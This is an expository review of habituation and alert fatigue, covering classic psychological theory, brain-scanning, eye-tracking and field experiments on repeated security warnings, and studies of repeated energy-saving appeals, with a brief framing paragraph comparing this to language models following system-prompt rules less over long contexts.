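# Habituation and fatigue from repeated warnings and ethical reminders, in people and in language models

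## What habituation is, and what else makes a warning lose force

Every morning an office worker opens a spreadsheet from a colleague, and the program displays the same notice that files from the internet can carry viruses. She reads the notice in the first week, but a month later she clicks it away too quickly to have read it. One likely cause is what psychologists call habituation, in which a response weakens as the same stimulus repeats and recovers after the stimulus has been absent for a time.

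The scoping review *Habituation to pain* dates the first research description of habituation to 1887 and notes that other fields have called it "adaptation", "extinction" or "fatigue". The last term is also used in "alert fatigue", a general name for declining attention to alerts, whatever the cause. The right remedy depends on the cause. A warning that has lost force through habituation may regain some of it after a pause or a change in appearance. If people ignore a warning because it is nearly always wrong, changing its appearance will not help for long, and the number of false alarms has to fall.

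Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have a similar worry. A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next output, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer or operator usually places a system prompt at the start of the context, containing instructions, including safety rules, that should hold throughout. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, over many steps, so a lot of text can accumulate after those rules. If the model then follows them less, the decline resembles a person's neglect of a familiar notice, though "attention" in a language model refers to a calculation over tokens and the cause may be quite different.

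### The marks of habituation

The standard description of habituation goes back to a list of characteristics that Thompson and Spencer drew up in 1966. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth item, long-term habituation. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, note that it has stayed fairly uncontroversial throughout. In plain words:

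1. The response to a repeated stimulus falls until it levels off.
2. If the stimulus stays away, the response recovers at least partly. This is spontaneous recovery.
3. After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the response falls faster or further than it did at first.
4. More frequent repetition makes the response fall faster or further, and also makes it recover sooner.
5. Weak stimuli lose their effect faster than strong ones, and very intense stimuli may lose none.
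6. Repetition can go on having an effect after the response has levelled off, for example by delaying recovery.
7. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so a new stimulus of the same general kind gets a stronger response.
8. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, brings back the response to the old one. This is dishabituation.
9. Dishabituation weakens when the interrupting stimulus itself repeats.
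10. Some of the decline can last for hours, days or weeks.

*Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) argues that only the first two are necessary. The other eight occur in some habituating systems but not others. This definition is broad enough to include both *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when jolted but gradually stops contracting as the jolts repeat, and a simple electronic circuit with a capacitor and a diode. Calling a decline habituation therefore describes its course over time but leaves its mechanism open.

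Items 4, 7 and 8 suggest that designers could try spacing a warning out, changing it, or interrupting the series. Item 7 is the reasoning behind polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance each time they are shown but keep the same message. Item 9 gives a reason to expect interruptions to become less effective as they are repeated.

### A worked example

Smart and colleagues reproduce the two necessary marks of habituation with a simple model, in which a memory of recent stimulation fades with time and the response shrinks as that memory grows. In a version with round numbers, the memory starts at 0, gains 1 at each exposure to a warning, and falls to half its value by the next exposure. The response to each exposure is 1/(1 + memory), using the memory's value just before the warning appears.

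At the first exposure the memory is 0 and the response is 1. The exposure raises the memory to 1, and half of that remains when the warning returns, so the second response is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The memory then rises to 1.5 and fades to 0.75, so the third response is 0.57. It rises to 1.75 and fades to 0.875, so the fourth is 0.53. The response levels off at 0.5, where the memory is 1, because each exposure then raises the memory to 2 and it halves back to 1 before the next.

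If no warning appears for five intervals after the fourth exposure, the memory halves five times, from 1.875 to about 0.06. The next response is 0.94, so recovery is nearly complete.

Closer spacing leaves the memory less time to fade. If the warning appears roughly three times as often, the memory keeps about 0.8 of its value between exposures, and the fall is much steeper:

| Memory kept between exposures | 1st response | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Level after many exposures | After a pause of five original intervals |
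|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

The division in the formula allows the response to shrink with repetition. If a system only added effects together and its output never dropped below zero, the second response would equal the first plus whatever remained of it, so repetition could never lower the peak. Smart and colleagues argue more generally that no linear system of this sort, with rules that stay fixed over time, can habituate.

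The example gets half of item 4 wrong, though. More frequent repetition should bring quicker recovery, but in this model the memory fades at the same rate whatever came before. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) describes an experiment by Davis on the startle response of rats, which suggests that this difference matters in practice. The response fell more steeply while the stimuli came at close intervals, but when all the rats later took the same test, those that had met the stimulus at wide intervals responded less, so their habituation had lasted better. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve a warning's force simply by showing it less often, although a rat's startle response is very different from a person's response to a dialog box. Smart and colleagues reproduce the quicker recovery by chaining a fast memory to a slow one. Frequent stimulation saturates the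 fast memory, so little reaches the slow one.

### Why the response falls

Researchers agree far more about the list than about what causes the items on it. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed a dual-process theory, in which repetition sets off two processes that develop independently. One is habituation proper, a weakening along the pathway from the stimulus to the response. The other is sensitization, a rise in general arousal that makes responses larger. The observed response combines the effects of both. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes recordings from the spinal cords of cats that support the idea, in which some neurons' activity fell with repetition and others' rose before it fell. The theory can explain why a siren is more upsetting the third time than the first and only later becomes easy to ignore.

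On this theory, dishabituation leaves habituation intact. The interrupting stimulus raises arousal, which temporarily increases responses to all stimuli, including the old one.

The other leading account, by the physiologist E. N. Sokolov, starts from the orienting reflex, which Ivan Pavlov nicknamed the "what-is-it" reflex. In response to something new, the head and eyes turn, the heart slows and the skin's electrical conductance changes. Sokolov writes in *Orienting Reflex Habituation* that as a stimulus repeats, the brain builds a model of it and compares each new occurrence with that model. The reflex occurs only when the two differ, and a larger mismatch triggers a larger reflex.

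*The orienting reflex to changes in a conceptual stimulus dimension* (1970) reports a test of the point about size. Four groups of twelve people watched numbers appear in order for ten trials while instruments recorded their skin response. The eleventh number was out of sequence by either 1 place or 11 places, forwards or backwards. The size of the jump largely determined the size of the response, and its direction made no difference. Each number in the series looked new, so the stored model must have included the counting rule as well as the look of the digits. Sokolov likewise reports that people can habituate to the meaning of a stimulus. If that holds for warnings, a new colour or border produces only a partial mismatch, because the reader already knows the message.

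Sokolov also treats dishabituation differently from Groves and Thompson, as a disturbance of the habituation process itself. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested the two views against each other. Twenty-four students heard ten identical tones, then one tone of a different pitch, then the original again, with 13 to 15 seconds between sounds. The response to the familiar tone went up after the odd one, and so did the students' general arousal. If Groves and Thompson's dual-process explanation were right, the students whose arousal rose most should also have shown the most dishabituation. But the correlation was only 0.21 when the students had no task and 0.17 when they were counting the tones, and neither differed reliably from zero. A study of 24 people could easily miss a weak link, so the result counts against arousal as the whole explanation but doesn't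 rule out a small role for it. Responses were larger throughout when the students had to count the tones, which fits Sokolov's observation that a habituated reflex returns when someone says that the stimulus now matters.

Habituation can also depend on where a stimulus occurs. Dissegna and colleagues give the example of someone who no longer notices a bedside clock's ticking, but lies awake listening to it after moving the clock to the living room and going to bed on the sofa. In a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner, a stimulus draws a weaker response when its representation is already active in short-term memory. A recent showing can activate that representation, and so can familiar surroundings that the person has come to associate with the stimulus. Widely spaced repetition gives that association more time to form, which would explain the durable loss in the rats given widely spaced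 repetitions. The evidence in people is limited and mixed. In one experiment that Dissegna and colleagues review, people learned to ignore a distracting flash against a countryside photograph, but it caught their attention again against an industrial one. In another, skin responses stayed habituated when the experimenters changed the picture on the monitor or the furniture in the room.

Gershman explains habituation by its function. Defensive responses use up resources or forgo them, as when a *Mimosa* plant folds its leaflets at a raindrop and loses photosynthesis. An organism therefore benefits from responding in proportion to the probability of danger. Each repetition of a mild signal adds evidence that the true level of danger is below the threshold for concern, so the response weakens, while repetition of an intense signal adds evidence that the level is above it, so the response grows.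 In this account, a single process produces both habituation and sensitization, which Groves and Thompson explained with two processes.

### Other causes that look the same

Click logs show only that people heed a warning less than they used to. At least five things besides habituation can produce the same pattern.

Fatigue is the oldest alternative explanation, and Rankin and colleagues' definition of habituation excludes any decline caused by a tired muscle or a dulled sense organ. A new stimulus can distinguish the two, because fatigue should weaken the response to that as well. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, included this test in a brain-scanning experiment. Twenty-two people saw 40 images six times each, half of them security warnings and half ordinary program screens. Another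 20 program screens appeared once each, scattered among the repeats. The brain regions whose activity fell with repetition responded more to these new screens than to the last showing of the repeated images, which fatigue alone would not explain. The one exception was the response to warnings in the right anterior insula.

Overload arises from the total number of alerts. A nurse with several monitors sounding at once may miss an alarm she has never heard before, and overload is one candidate explanation for alert fatigue in hospitals. An experimenter could test for it by showing one alert a fixed number of times while varying the number of other alerts. If overload is the cause, responses should weaken as the other alerts increase, equally for new and old alerts, and recover as soon as the other alerts decrease. Habituation should instead depend on a person's past exposure to the particular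 alert. Any new alert used in the test must be clearly different from the rest, because habituation to one beep may partly carry over to a similar one.

Learned distrust is the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of alarm systems set the threshold very low to miss as few critical events as possible, so most alarms turn out to be false. Operators then trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all.

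LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied this with a simulated winter. In each trial, participants read a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, received advice from a decision aid, and chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. False alarms contributed to people's failure to follow the advice, which PreventionWeb describes as the first evidence of the effect for weather warnings. By contrast, in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants who watched road scenes ignored the warning sounds about as often whether or not the sounds were mostly reliable, although some earlier simulator studies had found that drivers heed reliable warnings more. Adherence, the share of warnings that people obey, evidently does not track the false-alarm rate in any simple way.

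A study can separate distrust from habituation by keeping the number of warnings the same and changing only whether they are true. An experiment on wild birds, reported in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, comes close to this. Western Australian magpies heard eight recorded alarm calls in a row, with or without a snake present. Without a snake, the time the birds spent vigilant fell from 59.4 percent after the first call to 9.1 percent after the eighth. With a snake, it fell from 71.6 to 56.1 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Repetition alone cannot explain the gap, since the number of calls was the same, but seeing a snake also gives a bird its own reason to stay alert.

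The boundary between distrust and habituation is blurry. If Gershman is right that habituation amounts to learning that a signal means no harm, a false alarm is just especially clear evidence of this. Dissegna and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Hall and Rodriguez, in which a stimulus loses its force because nothing ever follows it. In practice, distrust and habituation differ in how the response recovers. A pause should revive a habituated response, but someone who has concluded that an alarm is worthless has no reason to trust it more after a week without alarms, and will probably need to see it give a correct warning.

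A warning can also lose force through automatic habit, a learned sequence of acts that a cue sets off and that serves some purpose, such as getting the warning out of the way. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) places habituation at the stage where a person attends to a warning and habit at the stage where the person acts on it. Someone can therefore notice a warning and still dismiss it by habit. Eye-tracking can help distinguish the two, since habituation should show up as fewer and shorter looks at the warning. Another test is to swap the positions of the warning's buttons. A click where the "continue" button used to be is good evidence of habit.

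Finally, people may read a warning, understand it and decide not to follow it. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that residents who stay put when the authorities urge them to evacuate have cited the cost of travel, the dangers of the highway, inconvenience and the risk of looting. These reasons can apply to the first warning a person receives, so someone can refuse without having become less responsive to warnings. People who decide this way can usually describe the warning and explain why they didn't follow it. Their behaviour also changes as soon as their circumstances do, for instance when someone offers them transport and guards the street, but a pause between warnings does not affect it.

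The office worker may have made this kind of judgement, since she knows her colleague and the file has been harmless every day for a month. Showing her the same notice on a file from a stranger would help test this. If she stops to read it, judgement is the likelier explanation, but if she clicks it away just as fast, habituation or habit is more likely. The test isn't conclusive, because a stranger's message is also a change of surroundings, which can revive a habituated response on its own.

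## Experiments with repeated security warnings: brain, eyes and behaviour

Researchers have mostly inferred habituation to warning dialogs from behaviour. People ignored a warning they had seen many times, and familiarity seemed the most likely reason. From 2015, a group at Brigham Young University tried to observe attention decline as it happened by scanning people's brains, tracking their eyes and recording their mouse movements while the same warnings appeared repeatedly. They also tested whether polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance, would hold attention for longer.

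### What a brain scanner can measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue, about 3 millimetres across in the Brigham Young work. More oxygen-rich blood flows to active neurons, so the signal is a rough, slightly delayed measure of local activity. Many brain regions respond less to a picture the second time it appears, an effect neuroscientists call repetition suppression.

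Kirwan and colleagues describe two explanations for this suppression. Neurons that have just fired may be briefly less able to fire again, or the brain may predict what is coming and respond mainly to what it failed to predict, which is close to Sokolov's idea of a stored model. Some experiments favour prediction, because the suppression depended on how often people expected a picture to repeat, although in one of them expectation mattered only while people were attending to the pictures. If the cause is neurons' brief loss of responsiveness, a gap between warnings should be enough to prevent it, but if the cause is prediction, users could come to expect the changes in a polymorphic warning too.

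A warning may remain effective even as the brain's response to it weakens. Vance and colleagues point out that someone who knows a warning well may recognise it at a glance and still obey it every time. Researchers can use fMRI to measure where and how quickly the brain's response declines, but they need to observe behaviour to know whether the warning has stopped working.

### The first few showings

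In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with later showings.

The group then looked for changes in appearance that would slow the fall. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) reports a scanning experiment that tested 12 variations, drawn from earlier research on warnings, on 25 people. Four variations held attention best: adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, and making it zoom in. Picking the best four of twelve tends to exaggerate their advantage, since some will have done well by luck, so the separate experiment that followed is better evidence. In it, 80 people saw the four variations on their own computers,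 and the researchers used mouse movements to estimate attention. People again lost attention to the changing warnings more slowly than to conventional ones.

The brain-scanning experiment by Kirwan and colleagues suggests that people habituate to threatening messages much as they do to neutral ones. Participants saw images, including security warnings and ordinary program screens, for three seconds each and pressed a key to say whether each was common or uncommon in their experience. Activity changed with repetition in 15 brain regions. In 13 of them it fell, and it was still falling at the sixth showing. Security warnings drew a stronger response than program screens in three regions, including the right anterior insula, which other researchers have linked to the anticipation of harm. But the responses to both shrank at about the same rate. In parts of the visual system, the response to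 warnings fell more slowly, though it had also been weaker to begin with.

The two regions whose activity rose belong to the default mode network, which becomes more active when people engage less with a task. Kirwan and colleagues suggest that their participants' minds had begun to wander. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Participants kept pressing keys on more than 94 percent of trials, and because the task had no correct answers, the researchers couldn't check whether the judgements got worse. It is similarly uncertain whether the insula's activity reflected fear, since that region also responds to general arousal and nobody asked the participants how the warnings made them feel.

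### A working week in the scanner

A single session cannot measure recovery, which is half of the definition of habituation. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images, of which 160 were security warnings and the rest were program screens. Forty different warnings appeared four times each per day. Twenty kept their usual appearance, while the other twenty appeared each time with a different one of the four variations that had done best in the earlier work. To keep participants engaged, the researchers had them rate the severity of each warning on a four-point scale.

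An eye-tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. The average number per image fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. According to the fitted estimates, each repetition within a day reduced the count by about 0.25, so it fell by about 0.76 between the first and last of a warning's four daily showings. Overnight, it recovered by an average of 0.37, about half of that loss. The remaining loss of roughly 0.4 fixations a day accounts for most of the fall over the week.

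Brain activity followed a similar course, falling within each session in the visual areas and from day to day in the insula on both sides. Four regions recovered overnight, although not reliably before the fifth session. Vance and colleagues had predicted that recovery would shrink over the week, but the brain scans did not confirm this. The researchers count the eye-tracking result as support, but the chi-square they report for it, 2.64, ordinarily corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, which is too weak to rely on.

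Changing the warnings slowed the decline. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 per repetition for fixed warnings and 0.20 for changing ones, which is about a third slower. Over the whole week, the decline was closer to a fifth slower. Neither the eye data nor the brain scans showed greater overnight recovery for the changing warnings. Vance and colleagues had expected more recovery because they thought a less stable memory of the warning would fade faster, but it apparently didn't.

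The benefit came from a small set of variations. By the fifth day, participants were seeing each version of a warning for the fifth time, and the changing warnings still held more of their initial attention than unchanging ones did. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues conclude in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), an earlier report on the same scans, that designers can rotate a few simple versions rather than invent a new one for every showing.

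The size of the benefit from changing the warnings is less certain than its direction. Participants looked at the changing warnings fewer times overall because the animated versions kept their eyes from settling, so the researchers compared how fast the fixations declined rather than their number. For the brain scans, they selected regions that showed the expected pattern and then measured its strength in those same regions, which exaggerates it. They justified the small sample with a pilot study in which the effect of repetition was large enough to detect with four people, but detecting the much smaller difference between fixed and changing warnings takes more people.

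Participants also saw 160 security warnings in about a quarter of an hour, a far faster rate than any office worker would experience. Vance and colleagues argue in the 2017 report that this made the test harder, so warnings that vary should do even better at an ordinary pace. They may be right, but if people resemble Davis's rats, wider spacing could also make the decline in response last longer.

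They also argue from the scans that habituation is an automatic product of biology, with no wilful carelessness involved. But the scans can't rule out carelessness, because activity in people's visual areas would also fall if they deliberately stopped looking at the warnings.

### Three weeks on students' own phones

The second experiment that Vance and colleagues published in 2018 measured behaviour, at a rate of exposure to warnings much closer to that of everyday life. Students at an American university evaluated Android apps from an online store. The researchers had built the store but told the students that the research team had no connection to it. Every weekday for three weeks, it offered ten apps in a new category, and the students installed three on their own phones and ranked them.

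Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Many were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Four were risky: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The instructions told students never to install an app that requested any of these four, and that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the four risky requests before starting, so a student who later installed one of these apps was breaking a rule they had known from the start.

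One group saw a warning that always looked the same, although the requests listed in it varied. For the other group, the warning's appearance changed at random each time. The researchers made 16 versions, half of them animated, including one that flipped over as it appeared. Each student in this group saw four versions over four days and then moved on to another four. Because the cycle lasted four days, new versions did not always arrive just after a weekend, so the researchers could separate the effect of novelty from the effect of a rest. Students saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, and about a third of these contained a risky request.

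At the start, both groups rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group that saw the same warning every time rejected 55 percent, while the group that saw a changing warning rejected 76 percent. Varying the warning therefore prevented 21 percentage points of the 32-point drop.

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the odds of rejecting a risky app, meaning the chance of rejecting it divided by the chance of installing it. These odds began at about 8 to 1, and each further showing of the fixed warning multiplied them by about 0.973. The loss per warning is small, but after 70 warnings, about as many as a student saw in the whole experiment, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1, or a 55 percent chance of rejection. For the changing warning, the multiplier was about 0.988, which from the same starting odds gives a 78 percent chance after 70 warnings, close to the 76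 percent observed.

If adherence in the group with changing warnings kept falling at this rate, it would reach 55 percent after about 157 warnings, or between six and seven weeks. This may be too pessimistic, because habituation usually levels off. But the experiment ended while adherence in that group was still falling, so it does not show whether changing the warnings prevents the loss or mostly postpones it.

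After a day or more without a warning, the odds of rejecting a risky app roughly doubled, though the estimate is imprecise and only just significant in a one-sided test. As in the scanner experiment, varying the warnings slowed the decline, but recovery was about the same in both groups.

Of the 134 students who started, 32 dropped out within the first seven days, and the analysis excludes them. Of the remaining 102, 55 saw the fixed warning and 47 saw the changing one. If the groups started out equal, the changing-warning group lost 20 students and the other lost 12. Students who found the changing warnings irritating may have been more likely to leave, and if they were also less careful, their leaving would make the changing warning look more effective than it was. The students who stayed averaged about 22 years old, had just learned the rule, and had some reason to fear for their course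 credit. Ordinary phone users have had no such preparation, so the starting figure of 87 percent in particular may not apply to them.

The students may also have followed the warnings less over time because they came to distrust them, since installing a risky app never did them any harm. Vance and colleagues reply that both groups had this experience, yet adherence held up much better in the group whose warnings changed appearance. This is a good argument that distrust doesn't explain the whole decline. Distrust could still explain the 11 points that adherence fell in that group, since changing a warning's appearance does little to restore trust.

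### Variation or a more striking design

The changing warnings in these experiments also tended to be more conspicuous than the fixed ones, because they turned red, carried symbols or moved. Strong stimuli lose their effect more slowly than weak ones, so a warning that was always red or always jiggling might have achieved some of the same benefit. A third group with one striking, unchanging warning would have tested this. Both groups started at 87 percent, which counts slightly against this explanation, since a more striking warning should have worked better from the beginning, though at that level there was little room for improvement.

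Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), a separate group of researchers, provide stronger evidence in *Your Attention Please*. They tested "attractors", changes to a dialog that direct attention to its most important text. Some attractors altered only colour or contrast. Others disabled a button until the user had moved the mouse over the text or typed it out. In one experiment, online workers clicked "yes" to dismiss a series of pop-ups. At some point the text changed and told them to click "no" to finish early. According to Vance and colleagues, only 14 percent noticed the change at once. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, add that the attractors based on colour and contrast were as vulnerable to habituation as a plain dialog, while those that required an action did significantly better. A striking appearance alone therefore seems to offer little protection. However,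 the pop-ups came very fast, and none of these attractors changed between showings.

A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how many dialogs people dismissed before the text changed. Busse and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the original software. They compared the plain dialog with a "swipe" version, in which people had to move the cursor across the important text from left to right before they could choose "yes". For both experiments, the table gives the percentage of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, calculated from the counts.

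| Dialogs dismissed before the text changed | Plain, original | Plain, repeat | Swipe, original | Swipe, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 28 | 58 | 55 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 | 58 | 44 |
| 20 | 21 | 15 | 55 | 37 |

In both experiments, people missed the change more often after more repetitions of the plain dialog, and swiping helped them notice it at every level of repetition, but the exact rates did not replicate. Swiping seemed almost immune to habituation in the original, but in the repeat the share of swipers who noticed the change fell from 55 to 37 percent. Swiping was also slower. In the repeat, people spent a median of 4.7 seconds on the twentieth swipe dialog and 2.0 seconds on the twentieth plain one. Typing out the text also resisted habituation in the original, but it stayed slow and annoyed people.

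People who missed the new text in these experiments lost a few minutes at most. Busse and colleagues tested whether people would be more careful if they had money to lose, in a larger experiment where 1,236 online workers decided whether to open messages. The workers were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost all their earnings if they accepted an unknown sender. The researchers offered everyone the full amount afterwards. Compared with no bonus, the smaller payment lowered the share of wrong choices by about 12 percentage points and the larger one by about 14. Showing 20 dialogs before the first message from an unknown sender raised the share of wrong choices by about 16 points, and swiping removed nearly all of that increase.

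Because a few cents made such a difference, neglect of warnings seems to depend partly on how much effort people think a dialog is worth. This counts against the view that people can't help tuning warnings out, but is compatible with Sokolov's account of habituation, in which the importance of a stimulus also matters. The effect of the 20 dialogs is harder to interpret because people in that condition also saw a smaller proportion of dangerous messages. They may have become careless through repetition or because they learned that danger was rare.

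An older design mainly targeted the physical habit of clicking. For a laboratory study in 2007, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón built email warnings that showed their options in random order. According to Zaaba, Lim and colleagues (2021) in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the final option, which confirmed the user's choice, also stayed inactive until the dialog had been on screen for a set time. In risky situations, people ignored these warnings less often than conventional ones. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón attributed this to reduced habituation, but random order also stops people from automatically clicking in a familiar place. Other versions gave users a further reason to take care by telling them that someone else could read their answers. Because the design changed several things at once, the study shows that the combination worked but not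 which changes were responsible.

Most of the evidence for varying the appearance of warnings comes from the Brigham Young group, which also designed the variations. Zaaba and colleagues mention a test by other researchers in which 30 people saw standard warnings and five polymorphic ones, and most spent longer looking at the polymorphic ones. They could have been paying closer attention, but an unfamiliar layout also takes longer to read.

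### When harmless notices wear out real warnings

The experiments so far repeated the warnings themselves, but people see harmless notifications much more often. In one count, 40,191 Android users received an average of 26 notifications a day. If habituation to these carries over to anything that looks similar, which psychologists call generalization, people could be habituated to a security warning before they see it.

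Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), tested the idea on 600 online workers, who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a notice reported their score and they had to click "continue". Each person also saw one of four simulated Firefox security warnings, either after the first picture, before they had seen any score notices, or after the fifteenth, when they had seen 14. Two of the warnings, about sharing the user's location and installing a browser extension, looked much like the score notice. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained macros (small programs inside the file), looked quite different.

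The 14 harmless notices made people more likely to accept the similar-looking warnings. The share who allowed access to their location rose from about 25 to 46 percent, and the share who installed the extension rose from about 25 to 39 percent, although the increase for the extension was barely significant in a one-sided test. Acceptance of the two different-looking warnings did not detectably increase. Across all four warnings, people who had seen the notices also moved the mouse about 37 percent faster.

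To check for fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. People who saw the duck after 15 pictures responded about as fast as those who saw it after one, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Practice is harder to exclude, because participants may have learned where to click, and that skill would transfer best to dialogs with a similar layout.

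The four warnings also differed in more than appearance. Only about 3 percent of people agreed to save the program when that message came first, so they seem to have seen it as a different kind of request from the start. An ideal test would show the same message in two designs, only one of which resembled the score notice.

Time pressure may also have contributed, since participants had ten seconds to sort each picture. In another Brigham Young study, described in Security Magazine, 74 percent of people ignored a security message that appeared as they were closing a web page, and 87 percent ignored one that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. Rates this high can occur without habituation. Jeff Jenkins, the study's lead author, recommends delaying warnings until the user is not busy.

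A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments on generalization, two in the field and one with fMRI. Making warnings look different from ordinary notifications reduced the carry-over from notifications to warnings, and so did requiring a different kind of action in response. The paper also argues that the carry-over can occur even in people who know which dialogs are warnings, because it happens without their awareness. Making warnings distinct conflicts with ordinary interface design, since Apple, Microsoft and other software companies encourage developers to make all their dialogs look and behave alike.

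## Field experiments with repeated moral appeals

The warnings in the Brigham Young experiments mostly concerned a risk to the reader's own phone or computer. A moral appeal asks people to give something up for others, and often nobody checks whether they do. If people respond less over time, they may have become used to the message, as happens with warnings, or tired of the sacrifice. The most detailed evidence comes from a Japanese experiment in which researchers sent households the same request many times, stopped for about three months, then started again.

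### Saving electricity in Kyoto

In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) followed 691 households in Kyoto prefecture through the summer of 2012 and the following winter. They randomly assigned 154 households to receive requests to save electricity at peak hours, 384 to pay higher prices at those hours, and 153 to a control group. Every household got a display and a smart meter that recorded its electricity use each half hour.

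The researchers told the request group at the outset that society would need to save a lot of electricity at peak hours because supply would be very limited. Then, on the afternoon before any weekday with a forecast high above 31°C in summer or below 14°C in winter, they texted these households to ask them to cut their use the next day, from 1 to 4 pm in summer and from 6 to 9 pm in winter. Only the date and hours in the message changed. On the same days, the price group received a similar request and was also told that electricity would cost 65, 85 or 105 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the usual 25 or so.

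There were 15 of these days in summer and 21 in winter. Ito and colleagues estimated effects for groups of three days rather than single days, so that each group contained one day at each price. The table shows how much less electricity the households used than the control group, with standard errors in brackets. The units are hundredths of a log point, which are close to percentages but slightly too high for the larger effects (8.3 is a cut of 8.0 percent, and 18.4 is a cut of 16.8 percent).

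| Days | Request, summer | Price, summer | Request, winter | Price, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8.3 (2.4) | 18.4 (2.3) | 8.3 (3.0) | 18.5 (2.7) |
| 4–6 | 3.3 (2.5) | 19.8 (2.7) | 2.3 (3.4) | 20.5 (3.5) |
| 7–9 | 0.5 (2.9) | 17.4 (2.8) | −0.3 (2.9) | 16.0 (2.8) |
| 10–12 | 1.5 (2.8) | 15.4 (2.9) | 3.3 (2.9) | 16.1 (2.8) |
| 13–15 | 0.3 (2.8) | 12.7 (3.1) | 1.1 (2.6) | 16.0 (2.8) |
| 16–18 | – | – | 1.6 (3.0) | 17.0 (2.9) |
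| 19–21 | – | – | 1.1 (3.1) | 16.8 (3.1) |

The request cut use by 8 percent over the first three days and had no detectable effect after that, though it may still have had a small one. For days 7 to 9 of the summer, a rough 95 percent range (two standard errors either way) runs from a saving of about 6 percent to an increase of about 5 percent. Nine of the ten later estimates are savings, and they average about 1.5 percent, which is too small to detect reliably with 154 households.

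The shape of the decline is also uncertain. Ito and colleagues describe it as roughly exponential, like habituation in animals. But only two of the four later summer estimates and two of the six later winter estimates differ significantly from the first at the 5 percent level. A sudden drop would therefore fit about as well as a smooth curve.

After the pause, the request was as effective as it had been at the start. Ito and colleagues call this dishabituation, though it is closer to spontaneous recovery. The two seasons matched exactly partly by luck, since the first winter effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 14 percent. The winter request also differed from the summer one because it asked people to cut back in the evening, when they wanted heating, rather than in the afternoon, when they wanted air conditioning. Such a change might revive a habituated response even without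 a pause, since people who were tired of using less air conditioning might still be willing to use less heating.

Higher prices reduced electricity use by 14 to 17 percent, depending on the price. This effect appeared to weaken only on the last three summer days, all in September, when Japanese households use less air conditioning and so have less to turn off. The price group also kept using about 8 percent less at peak hours in the three months after each season's high prices ended, while the request group's use returned to the control group's level. In a later survey, the price group were more likely than the control group to report using air conditioners, heaters and other appliances efficiently, but the request group were not.

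These households were volunteers. The researchers wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in the area, and 1,659 agreed to take part. After excluding students, people without internet access and households that generated their own electricity, the researchers were left with 691, or 1.7 percent of those contacted. Each household received the equipment free and about 240 dollars. The households resembled a random local sample in income and electricity use, but people who volunteer for an energy study, and accept payment for it, may feel more obliged to help than their neighbours do. The initial 8 percent is therefore probably too high for the general public. It's harder to guess how volunteering affected the speed of the decline.

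### Reports that keep working for years

Some repeated appeals last much longer. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied the Opower programme, which has repeatedly mailed home energy reports to more than six million American households. The reports compare a household's consumption with that of others and suggest ways to save energy.

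At first, households cut their use within days of receiving a report, but according to a draft of the same paper by Allcott and Rogers (2012), their efforts began to fade in less than two weeks. They cut back again after the next report. As the reports kept coming, these swings became smaller.

Households were still responding to new reports after two years, so the smaller swings probably did not mean that people had begun to ignore the reports. When the reports stopped at that point, the effect shrank by only 10 to 20 percent a year. Many households had apparently turned an occasional effort into a routine or made some lasting change at home.

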